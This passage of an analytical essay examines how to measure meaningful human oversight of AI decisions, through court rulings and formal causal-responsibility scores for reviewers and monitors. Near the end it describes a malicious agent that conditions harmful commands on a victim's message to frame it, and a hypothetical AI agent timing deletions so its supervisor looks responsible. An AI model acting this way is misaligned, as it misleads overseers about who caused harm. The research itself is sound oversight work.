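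The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

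A bank can lend to someone with a bad credit score, so under the but-for test it is fair to say that the bank makes the decision. The CJEU still held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22, and applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

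This is close to replacing the person with a constant. If a rule that rejected every low score replaced the bank's loan officers, almost every applicant with a low score would get the same answer as before. But Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Officers who often agree with the score might be copying it, or they might be checking income and debts themselves and reaching the same view. The judgment concerns lenders that draw "strongly" on the score, which points to copying. One could test this by giving officers some files with deliberately wrong scores and seeing whether they notice.

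In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers at Uber. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The lower court had accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention". Deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. In principle this is a strong safeguard, because either employee could prevent a deactivation by disagreeing.

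The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees did. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, reports their view that Uber had not shown the investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver before a final decision. Jacob Turner explained in a 2023 note for Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated. The lower court had looked mainly at the employees' authority, while the appeal court asked what effect they had. The ruling means that a company relying on human review has to be able to demonstrate that review, but it does not prove that the team approved everything.

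In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €825 million, on Uber for automating driver suspensions, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Even a careful review of that kind can restore a driver's account but comes too late to prevent the suspension or the days of work lost to it.

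Timing also matters under UK rules that took effect in February 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, explains that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For involvement to be meaningful, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Occasional spot checks would presumably fall short, since a person who looks at one decision in fifty has no say in the other forty-nine. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

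These legal tests depend on whether a refusal would take effect and whether the person genuinely considers the case, not on whether another check would have produced the same result. This is presumably because the tests protect the borrower or the driver, who may want a person to consider the case even if software would have caught the mistake.

### When few requests deserve refusal

A reviewer accused of rubber-stamping has an obvious defence, which is that nearly all the requests were fine. The defence can be a good one. Let $b$ be the proportion of requests that deserve refusal, $c$ the proportion of those that the reviewer refuses, and $f$ the proportion of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The overall refusal rate is

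$$r = bc + (1 - b)f.$$

The reviewer who refused 30 of 1,000 requests could have caught all 30 dangerous ones, caught 30 of 300, or missed every dangerous one and refused 30 harmless ones. A better AI also lowers $b$, so the refusal rate can fall while the reviewer works as before.

The ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). On that wording, routine agreement is a reason to investigate but does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. This is sensible, because a reviewer who fears for their job may read every file and still agree with everything.

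Vigilance, as Carey and Everitt define it, fits the reviewer's defence too, because it requires refusal only where refusal is needed. But if no dangerous request ever arrives, an attentive reviewer and one who would sign anything both satisfy the definition, and their records look the same. The way to tell them apart is to test them on requests that deserve refusal. An organisation can mix some into the normal flow without telling the reviewer, and make sure that an approval has no real effect. (Researchers have run tests of this kind with planted dangerous commands for coding agents.)

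Such a test also avoids a difficulty that Carey and Everitt acknowledge. Vigilance depends on what is truly good for the human, and if anyone could write that down in full, the AI could pursue it directly and would need instructions much less. A tester only has to know the right answer to each planted request.

Planting more requests makes the test stricter. A reviewer who misses one dangerous request in ten has about a 35% chance of catching all ten planted requests, but about a 4% chance of catching all thirty if thirty are planted. The planted requests also have to resemble dangers that could really occur, and a tester can't plant a danger that nobody has thought of. The reviewer should see them in the usual form. If the AI normally writes a one-line summary of each request, it should summarise the planted ones too, since a reviewer who would spot a destructive command shown in full might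 approve it when it is summarised as "routine clean-up".

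## Degree of responsibility: counting the changes needed to make an agent pivotal

When the reviewer and the monitor both veto a deletion, the reviewer is not pivotal, but would have been if the monitor had let the deletion through. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a definition of causation on this idea. They count a choice as a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some permitted contingency, a version of events in which certain other variables have different values. One can then score the choice by how many variables have to change before it becomes pivotal.

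### What counts as a cause

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give three conditions for a choice $X = x$ to be a cause of an outcome $\varphi$. The notation $[X \leftarrow x']\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would hold if we set $X$ to $x'$ and let the rest of the model respond.

The choice and the outcome must both have happened. A veto that nobody cast causes nothing.

The outcome must also depend on the choice in some contingency. To check this, we divide the variables into two groups. $Z$ contains $X$ and whatever carries its effect to the outcome, and $W$ contains the rest. We then look for an alternative choice $x'$ and a setting $w'$ of the variables in $W$ such that

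$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w']\ \neg\varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad [X \leftarrow x,\ W \leftarrow w',\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\ \varphi .$$

The left formula is the but-for test applied within the contingency. The right formula requires the actual choice to produce the outcome in the contingency too, even if we reset any subset $Z'$ of the other variables in $Z$ to their actual values $z^*$. This stops an agent from getting credit for a process that never ran.

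Finally, the cause must contain nothing unnecessary. If a veto stopped the deletion, the veto combined with an unrelated event is not a cause of the stop.

With two vetoes, $S = \max(H, M)$ and $H = M = 1$. We put $M$ in $W$ and set it to 0. The deletion then stops if the human vetoes and goes ahead otherwise, so the human's veto is a cause. By the same argument, the monitor's veto is also a cause.

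### The score

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of variables in $W$ whose values have to change before the outcome depends on the agent. A choice that is not a cause scores 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six voters is already pivotal, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote is pivotal, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 1,001 to 0, each voter scores 1/501.

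When the human and the monitor both veto, each scores 1/2, because the other's veto must be removed to make either one pivotal. If three humans and one AI all veto, each scores 1/4, because three other vetoes must be removed.

Degree of responsibility clearly improves on the but-for test, under which the human was pivotal for only 17% of the 60 stops in the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions. The human now gets half credit for the 40 stops that both checks vetoed and full credit for the 10 that only the human vetoed, for a total of 30 out of 60, or 50%. When the monitor improves and catches those 10 as well, the human's figure falls to 25 out of 60, about 42%, rather than to zero, as it does under the but-for test.

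The score doesn't help with rubber stamps, because an approver who is pivotal every time also scores 1 every time.

### Suzy, Billy and the idle backup

A preempted cause is harder to score because its score depends on which variables the model contains. In the example of Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, the simplest model has a variable for each throw, $ST$ and $BT$, and one for the bottle shattering, $BS = \max(ST, BT)$. This equation has the same form as the two-veto equation, so Suzy and Billy each score 1/2, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

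Chockler and Halpern therefore add variables for which rock hits, as in the car model of late preemption:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\ 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

Both children actually throw, with $SH = 1$ and $BH = 0$. Billy scores 0, even though the bottle's shattering would depend on his throw if Suzy didn't throw. The definition requires the bottle to shatter in that contingency even if we set $BH$ back to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't.

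For Suzy, we can leave $BT$ at 1 and hold $BH$ at 0. If she doesn't throw, no rock hits and the bottle survives. No variable has changed from its actual value, so $k = 0$ and Suzy scores 1. The trouble is that in this contingency Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow misses. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to exclude unreasonable settings of this kind. With this one excluded, the cheapest contingency is that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's score drops to 1/2. (Their introduction gives her 1/2, and their worked example gives her 1 before considering the exclusion.)

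The driver with a standby braking system is like Suzy. The driver brakes, and the system is ready ($R = 1$) but stays idle ($A = 0$). If we may hold the system idle, the car hits the lorry unless the driver brakes, so the driver scores 1. If we may not, because a working system would have braked when the driver didn't, we have to switch it off ($R = 0$) to make the driver pivotal, and the driver scores 1/2. The idle system scores 0 in both versions.

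Both numbers are useful. The score of 1 reflects that the driver alone stopped the car, and adding more standby systems would not change it. The score of 1/2 reflects how much protection remained without the driver, and it would be 1/4 with three standby systems in sequence. A company has to choose one version before it compares sites, or a difference in modelling will look like a difference in human control.

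The extra variables don't distinguish the driver from the recruiter who chose between two AI models that would both have rejected an applicant. In the simple model of that case, the recruiter scores 1/2 for the rejection, because the choice would have been decisive if the other AI model would have accepted the applicant. The unchosen AI model also scores 1/2, even though it never assessed the applicant. If we add a variable recording that that model issued no rejection, its score falls to 0, but the recruiter's can then rise to 1 by the same reasoning as the driver's.

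### Only what actually happened

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the permitted contingencies stricter. He lets us hold other variables at their actual values but never change them. If $w$ stands for the actual values of $W$, the whole test of dependence becomes

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi .$$

His reason is that when people argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, they point to what happened, namely that her rock hit it and his did not. Suzy is still a cause under the new definition because we can hold $BH$ at 0. Billy is not a cause, and this is now much easier to show.

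The result is different for two simultaneous vetoes, because we may no longer suppose that the monitor let the deletion through. Neither veto is a cause by itself. The outcome changes only if both vetoes change, so the two are jointly a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". A measure that credits only causes would therefore give the reviewer zero credit, as under the but-for test.

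To give individuals any credit, the score has to count parts of causes. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) uses a version that does so:

$$\frac{1}{|X| + |W|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of choices in the joint cause, $|W|$ is the number of variables held fixed, and the total is as small as possible. Two vetoes again score 1/2 each, and four score 1/4 each. The driver with the standby system scores 1/2 even if we may hold the system idle, because holding a variable fixed now costs as much as changing one.

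Halpern also shows that an extra variable can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose the company's log has a field $N$ for deletions that the monitor stopped after the human had let them through:

$$N = \min(M,\ 1 - H), \qquad S = \max(H, N).$$

When both veto, $N = 0$. These are the equations of the standby backup, so the human's veto is now a cause by itself, and the monitor's veto isn't part of any cause. Under the 2004 score, the human can go from 1/2 to 1 and the monitor from 1/2 to 0, though both acted as before. Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, since the choice of variables reflects what we care about. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand a fire, but harder to accept when a company designs the log that others will use to judge its human oversight.

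### What the reviewer knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know everything relevant. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what the agent believed before acting. If the agent considers several situations $(M_i, u_i)$ possible, where $M_i$ is a structural model and $u_i$ its background conditions, and gives them probabilities $p_i$, the degree of blame for the choice is

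$$\sum_i p_i \cdot \text{(degree of responsibility in } (M_i, u_i)\text{)} .$$

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if all the rifles seem equally likely to be the loaded one, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

Suppose a reviewer vetoes a deletion without knowing whether the monitor is running. Let $p$ be the probability the reviewer assigns to the monitor vetoing it too. The reviewer's responsibility for stopping the deletion is 1/2 if the monitor also vetoes it and 1 if it does not, so the expected responsibility is $p/2 + (1 - p) = 1 - p/2$, which is 0.6 when $p = 0.8$.

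The same formula is more troubling when the reviewer approves a harmful deletion without reading it. If the monitor blocks the deletion, there is no harm to be responsible for. If it doesn't, the reviewer is pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degree of blame is therefore $1 - p$, or only 0.05 for a reviewer who is 95% sure the monitor will block the deletion. Once the records are gone, the reviewer knows that the monitor didn't block it, and the expected responsibility is 1.

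Chockler and Halpern leave the choice among these viewpoints open, noting that different legal theories use what the agent believed beforehand, should have believed, or believes afterwards. If the company had announced that the monitor was down for maintenance, the reviewer should have put $p$ at zero, and the degree of blame would be 1 from the start.

An agent can have some blame without being a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause, but the smaller one still has some degree of blame if it did not know how much the other would dump. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* later defined blameworthiness and intention using the agent's values as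 well as its beliefs.

None of this measures control, because a reviewer's false belief about the monitor changes how much blame the reviewer bears but not what the reviewer can prevent. It may still help predict when reviewers will feel entitled to stop reading.

### Why the scores are not shares

It is tempting to add up the scores of the humans and call the total the human share. With vetoes this seems to work, because two scores of 1/2 or four of 1/4 add up to 1. But the 11 voters in the unanimous election have a total of 11/6. If it takes $t$ votes to produce an outcome and $v$ people vote for it, each voter scores $1/(v - t + 1)$, and the total is

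$$\frac{v}{v - t + 1}.$$

This equals 1 when a single vote is enough, as with vetoes. When every vote is necessary, the total is $v$.

| Case | Each human | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI both veto | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three humans and one AI veto | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Human acts, backup held idle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human acts, holding the backup idle ruled out | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AI proposes, human must sign | 1 | 1 | 2 |
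| Human and AI could each veto, neither does | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing each score by the total doesn't solve the problem, because it removes a distinction present in the original scores. The human and the AI would each get 1/2 when both veto, although either veto alone would have been enough. They would also each get 1/2 when the AI proposes and the human signs, where both actions are needed.

Extra vetoes also dilute each person's score. If a company runs ten copies of the same scanner beside one reviewer and all eleven reject a deletion, the reviewer scores 1/11. If the company counts the copies as one check, the reviewer scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern recognise this problem. In their eleven-voter example, representing ten voters by one variable raises the remaining voter's score from 1/6 to 1/2. The problem is especially awkward for measuring the human share. If three humans and an AI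 all veto, the humans' scores total 3/4, but if we treat the humans as a bloc, the bloc and the AI each score 1/2.

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the smallest number of changes that would make the agent pivotal, however likely or unlikely those changes are. Suppose a deletion is stopped if either the reviewer or a monitor vetoes it, and the monitor misses one bad deletion in ten. In a second design, the reviewer can still veto alone, but the monitor is replaced by two independent monitors that must both object to block a deletion, and each misses one in ten. When everyone objects, the reviewer scores 1/2 in both designs, because one monitor has to change its verdict before the reviewer's veto is pivotal. But the reviewer is the only protection against 10% of bad deletions in the first design and 19% in the second. Similarly, a monitor that fails every other day lowers the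 reviewer's score as much as one that has never failed.

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables weights, so that an agent's score becomes its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of the variables in the contingency. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2, but the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their own definition both should score 1, with or without weights. If 100 pounds had been enough to break the porch, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1, which is the result they wanted. A reviewer and a monitor have no physical weights to measure, so whoever sets their weights also decides the human share of responsibility.

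The best reply to these objections is that the score measures how critical a cause is, not its share of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the score the same way. Chockler and Halpern also point out that a low score can be desirable, because an engineer who wants a fault-tolerant system should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the result. If a component scores 1/3, two others could have done its job, so the system can survive two failures at once.

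This answers the objection about adding up and gives the reviewer's 1/4 a clear meaning: three other vetoes would have to disappear before the decision depended on the reviewer. But the reviewer's score is a poor target for anyone trying to preserve human control, because the quickest way to raise it is to switch the monitor off.

A low score also should not excuse anyone. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy together shatter a $100 bottle and Billy cannot pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. An employer could take the same view of a reviewer who approves dangerous requests because several monitors are supposed to catch them.

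### Grading accidents among AI agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses the score in a system for working out which AI agents, robots and human supervisors in a group were responsible for an accident. Each message carries its author's signature and cites the messages it acts on, and the system keeps the messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which removes preempted causes. It grades the rest with the formula $1/(|X| + |W|)$, then reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the risk of harm falls. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, each gets 1/2. Du and Chen state that these grades are not shares and need not add up to one.

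Audita also has a variable for a required order that nobody gave, such as a supervisor's missing command to halt. In 74 simulated accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had halted the machines before the worker entered. Audita attributed each accident only to the missing halt order. A simpler method, which removes one recorded message at a time, wrongly attributed every accident to the machine.

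Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita's causal grades alone | 0.408 |
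| Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over coalitions | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties, correct answers visible | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, correct answers hidden | 0.159 |

The causal grades alone did no better than removing one message at a time. The improvement came from adding a list of each agent's duties and asking whether the agent had breached them. The live test probably provides little evidence about redundancy, because a solver and the aggregator were jointly at fault in 138 of the 145 failures, and Du and Chen describe the aggregator's lapse as a but-for cause in nearly every case where performing its duty would have prevented the failure.

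The simulated robot accidents tested redundancy directly, and the full system made no errors on them. This shows that the software applies its definitions correctly, but not that 1/2 is the right degree of responsibility when each of two commands was sufficient, because the correct answers use the same definition. The simulated cases of preemption are also easier than cases with a standby backup. The method of removing one message at a time made no errors on them either, so removing the real cause must have prevented the accident, with no backup to take over.

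One of Du and Chen's attacks matters for any measure based on pivotality because it makes an innocent victim a genuine but-for cause. The malicious agent follows the rule "if the victim's message is present, issue the harmful command". Across 600 simulated incidents, two such attacks always gave the victim a causal grade of 1, but Audita always acquitted the victim because the victim had breached no duty. Similarly, an AI agent that deleted records only on days when its supervisor logged in would make the supervisor pivotal for every deletion without the supervisor knowing it.

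Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, rely more heavily on roles. They object that existing scores tend to assign blame to whoever contributes most. In their model, an AI makes the decision itself when it is confident and asks a human when it is not. Suppose the AI decides wrongly without asking, and the human would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer of its rule for asking responsible. Chockler and Halpern's score also gives the failure to ask some weight, 1/2, because one change, to the human's judgement, would have made asking matter. But Qi and colleagues' reason is that a trustworthy AI should always consider whether a human could help, which counting changes cannot establish.

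### When actions succeed only sometimes

The $1/(k+1)$ score has no natural place for probabilities, such as the chance that a brake fails on ice. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) accounts for probabilities but doesn't use this score. Mu and Najib ask whether an agent's strategy completes a set of strategies that guarantees the outcome, then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility. Their work consists of theorems and a worked example.

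In the example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they crash. The first car would have stopped with probability 0.8 if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.4. Either one stopping would have prevented the crash. Mu and Najib calculate scores of 0.64 and 0.24. These add up to 0.88, which is how much the cars would have reduced the probability of a crash if both had braked, from 1 to 0.12.

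But-for dependence gives the first car 0.8 and the second 0.4, because the first could have prevented the crash in 80% of cases and the second in 40%. The total of 1.2 double-counts the 32% of cases ($0.8 \times 0.4$) in which both would have stopped. The Shapley value splits those cases equally, which takes 0.16 from each car and leaves 0.64 and 0.24.

So this method does give each agent a share of responsibility for whatever the agents could have changed together. For the two vetoes, it gives the human and the monitor 1/2 each, the same as Chockler and Halpern's score. The two methods differ on the standby backup. If the braking system's strategy is to brake whenever the driver doesn't, that strategy guarantees the stop, and so does the driver's strategy of braking. Each therefore gets 1/2, even though only the driver braked.

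## Crediting each agent whose choice was enough

Mu and Najib's idea of completing a set that guarantees the outcome comes from law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated it in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright later developed it as the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A set of choices is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the other agents do. An agent contributes if its choice belongs to a sufficient set of choices the agents actually made, and the set would not be sufficient without that choice.

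*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates the test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people are enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift. No walker is pivotal, because the other two could have lifted the trunk without help, and no walker could have lifted it alone. But any two of them form a set that is sufficient only if both lift, so all three contribute to the rescue.

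### The test on three small cases

When a human and a monitor both veto a deletion, the human's veto alone is a sufficient set for stopping it. Removing that veto leaves an empty set, which does not guarantee that the deletion is stopped, so the human contributes to the stop. The monitor contributes for the same reason. If only the human vetoes, only the human contributes.

Now suppose a deletion needs two signatures, one from a manager and one from an AI approver, and both sign. The signatures are sufficient only together, so under the NESS test both agents contribute. The but-for test gives the same result, since either agent could have prevented the deletion by refusing. A manager who signs everything contributes to every deletion under both tests, so the NESS test is no better than the but-for test at detecting rubber stamps.

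The standby backup is harder to judge. The driver brakes, and the automatic system is ready but does nothing. The driver contributes, because braking was enough to stop the car. Whether the system contributes depends on what we count as its choice. Braham and van Hees, like Mu and Najib, describe agents by their strategies, so the idle system contributes as much as the driver. If we count only what the system actually did, it doesn't contribute.

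### Each veto, or only the pair?

By counting both vetoes, the NESS test takes a side in a philosophical dispute. Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Individualists hold that each throw caused the break, and collectivists that only the two throws together did. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, gives four arguments for individualism. The one that bears most on control runs as follows:

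1. An event that does everything we expect of a cause is a cause.
2. We expect a cause to let us predict, explain and manipulate its effect, and to make the person behind it responsible.
3. Each throw does all of this. Knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the break, a harder throw would have broken the window more forcefully, and a court would hold each thrower responsible.
4. So each throw is a cause.

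The third premise is weaker for vetoes than for rocks. A veto has no force or speed, and two vetoes stop a deletion no more thoroughly than one. The reviewer's veto still predicts and explains the stop, and the reviewer is still answerable for it. But if the reviewer had approved the deletion, the stop would have been exactly the same. So for vetoes, the argument fails on manipulation, which is the part closest to control.

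Schaffer answers a related objection by the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who holds that predicting, explaining and bringing about an effect all require making it more probable. Neither rock does this, because the other makes the break certain anyway. Schaffer replies that a cause can even make its effect less probable. If a weak thrower breaks the window and thereby keeps a much stronger one from throwing, the weak throw caused the break even though it made a break less likely. This is a good reply about causation, but it doesn't show that the weak thrower had much control over whether the window broke.

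Collectivists argue that an effect depends on its cause, and that the stop depends on the pair of vetoes but on neither veto alone. The deletion would have gone ahead if neither veto had been cast, so they conclude that the pair is the cause. Schaffer's best objection uses the example of two rocks that break a window together. If each rock does nothing by itself, it is mysterious how the two break the window. If each rock causes part of the break, that part is already enough to shatter the glass, and it is hard to deny that the rock is a cause.

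A collectivist can reply that when each agent has a veto, either can stop the deletion alone, but only the two together can let it through. A company that employs a reviewer to prevent bad deletions needs the reviewer to be able to stop them, and individualists rightly credit the reviewer with that power. If the company also wants people to be able to reverse the machine's refusals, the reviewer needs the power to let a deletion through alone, and doesn't have it.

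### A measure that adds up to one

The NESS test gives a yes or a no. To get a number, Braham and van Hees count sets. Let $C_i$ be the collection of sufficient sets, made up of choices the agents actually made, that would not be sufficient without agent $i$'s choice. Agent $i$'s causal contribution is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\#C_i}{\sum_j \#C_j},$$

where $\#$ means the number of sets in the collection. The contributions always add up to one, and the formula is a close relative of the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power.

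When one human and one AI both veto, the sufficient sets are $\{H\}$, $\{M\}$ and $\{H, M\}$. The human is necessary only to $\{H\}$ and the AI only to $\{M\}$. Neither is necessary to $\{H, M\}$, because the other veto would still be enough. Each therefore contributes $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. When three humans and one AI all veto, each agent is necessary only to the set containing only its own veto. Each contributes 1/4, so the human share is 3/4.

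So far the results match Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. But in the unanimous election with eleven voters, each voter gets 1/11 instead of 1/6. When the deletion goes ahead with no veto from the human or the monitor, each of them gets 1/2 instead of 1, not counting the agent that proposed it. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, the human share is therefore 50% for both the 60 stops and the 940 actions that went ahead.

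Legal writers usually require the sufficient set to be minimal, meaning that removing any member would make it insufficient. Braham and van Hees drop this requirement because of a committee example, which also works with vetoes. Suppose a reviewer can block an action alone, any three of four monitors can block it together, and all five object. The reviewer belongs to one minimal set and each monitor to three, so counting minimal sets gives the reviewer 1/13 of the credit and each monitor 3/13. These shares are absurd, because the reviewer can do alone what takes three monitors. Braham and van Hees's formula also counts the sets in which one or two monitors join the reviewer, since their objections would not be enough without the reviewer's. This gives the reviewer 11/23 and each monitor 3/23.

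Like Chockler and Halpern's scores when divided by their total, the measure gives 1/2 each to two vetoers and to two necessary signers. One veto was enough to secure the result, so neither vetoer could have prevented it alone. The result required both signatures, so either signer could have prevented it, but neither could have secured it alone. The measure doesn't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a person in the process can do.

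Authority doesn't affect the measured contributions either. Braham and van Hees imagine a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would take priority, stays silent. Each officer contributes 1/2. Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible, and conclude that causal contribution does not in general give the degree of responsibility. A manager who watches an AI agent do damage and doesn't use an override is in the senior officer's position.

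An agent's credit also depends on who counts as one agent. If three firms each dump enough toxin to kill the fish in a river, each contributes 1/3. If the first firm then buys the third and keeps dumping both firms' toxin, the two remaining agents contribute 1/2 each, although the same toxin reaches the river. Braham and van Hees solve this by calculating the contribution of each action and then adding up the contributions of each agent's actions, which gives 2/3 to the merged firm and 1/3 to the other.

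This helps in measuring the human share, because three humans who veto alongside one AI now contribute 3/4 whether we count them separately or as a bloc, whereas treating them as a bloc changed the result under Chockler and Halpern's score. But ten copies of one scanner still cut a single reviewer's share to 1/11, and treating the copies as one agent no longer helps. To avoid this, one would have to argue that ten identical scans are a single action. Braham and van Hees divide quantities into equal units, such as half-litres of toxin, but a veto has no natural unit.

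### The driver who did not brake

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects that Braham and van Hees leave out everything between strategies and the outcome. As a result, they cannot distinguish a brake signal that arrived too late from the one that stopped the car. He restates the NESS test for structural models. Under his version, a choice causes an outcome if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other. In the standby case, the driver's braking then correctly counts as the cause of the stop, and the idle system causes nothing.

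Plain NESS fails if we change the case slightly. Suppose the driver is asleep and the system brakes, stopping the car. It takes two facts to guarantee that the system brakes: it is on, and the driver did not brake. A chain of NESS causes therefore runs from the driver's inaction to the stop, and the sleeping driver gets credit for it. In Beckers's version, an assassin who doesn't shoot becomes a cause of the victim's death, because a second assassin's bullet would have arrived too late to kill if the first had fired.

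His solution, the counterfactual NESS test, compares the choice with an alternative. If a choice causes an outcome along a path of variables, there must be an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along that path, or along a shorter path within it. With the driver's choice $D$, the system's braking $A$ and the stop $S$, the two paths are

$$\text{driver asleep: } D \to A \to S, \qquad \text{driver brakes: } D \to S.$$

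The sleeping driver fails the test, because braking would have caused the stop along $D \to S$, and both variables are on the longer path. The driver who brakes passes, because not braking would have led to the stop only through $A$, which is not on the shorter path.

The verdict can still change with the choice of variables. In the one-equation model of the recruiter and the two AI models, either pick leads to the rejection along the same direct path, so the recruiter is not a cause. If we add a variable for each AI model's rejection, the two picks work along different paths and the recruiter becomes a cause.

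Beckers also prefers his counterfactual NESS test to Halpern's 2015 definition, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. One of his reasons is an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the others to join in a murder, they obey, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. Beckers's test counts every member as a cause, while Halpern's definition counts only the leader, which Rosenberg and Glymour find morally intolerable.

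That is the better answer about murder, but I would hesitate to carry it over to control.

Beckers's test gives a copied decision the same credit as an independent one. If a reviewer always repeats the monitor's verdict and both veto, the reviewer still counts as a cause of the stop, because the reviewer's veto was sufficient. Under Halpern's definition, only the monitor counts as a cause. Crediting the one who copies makes sense for blame, since obeying an order should not excuse a gang member, but a reviewer who copies a machine adds no human control.

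For responsibility, Beckers also requires that the agent believed some other action would have made the outcome less likely or, failing that, would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The probability of the outcome comes first because of cases such as a man flipping a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance that his own choice causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. The second part covers a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will kill the prisoner anyway.

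The degree of responsibility combines the two parts. For an agent who is responsible for outcome $o$ through action $a$, it is

$$d = \big[P(o \mid a) - P(o \mid a'')\big] + \alpha \cdot \max\big(0,\ P(a \text{ causes } o) - P(a'' \text{ causes } o)\big).$$

Here $a''$ is the action that makes the outcome least likely. If several actions tie, it is the one among them least likely to cause the outcome. All probabilities are the agent's own, and $\alpha$ sets how much causing the outcome counts relative to making it more likely.

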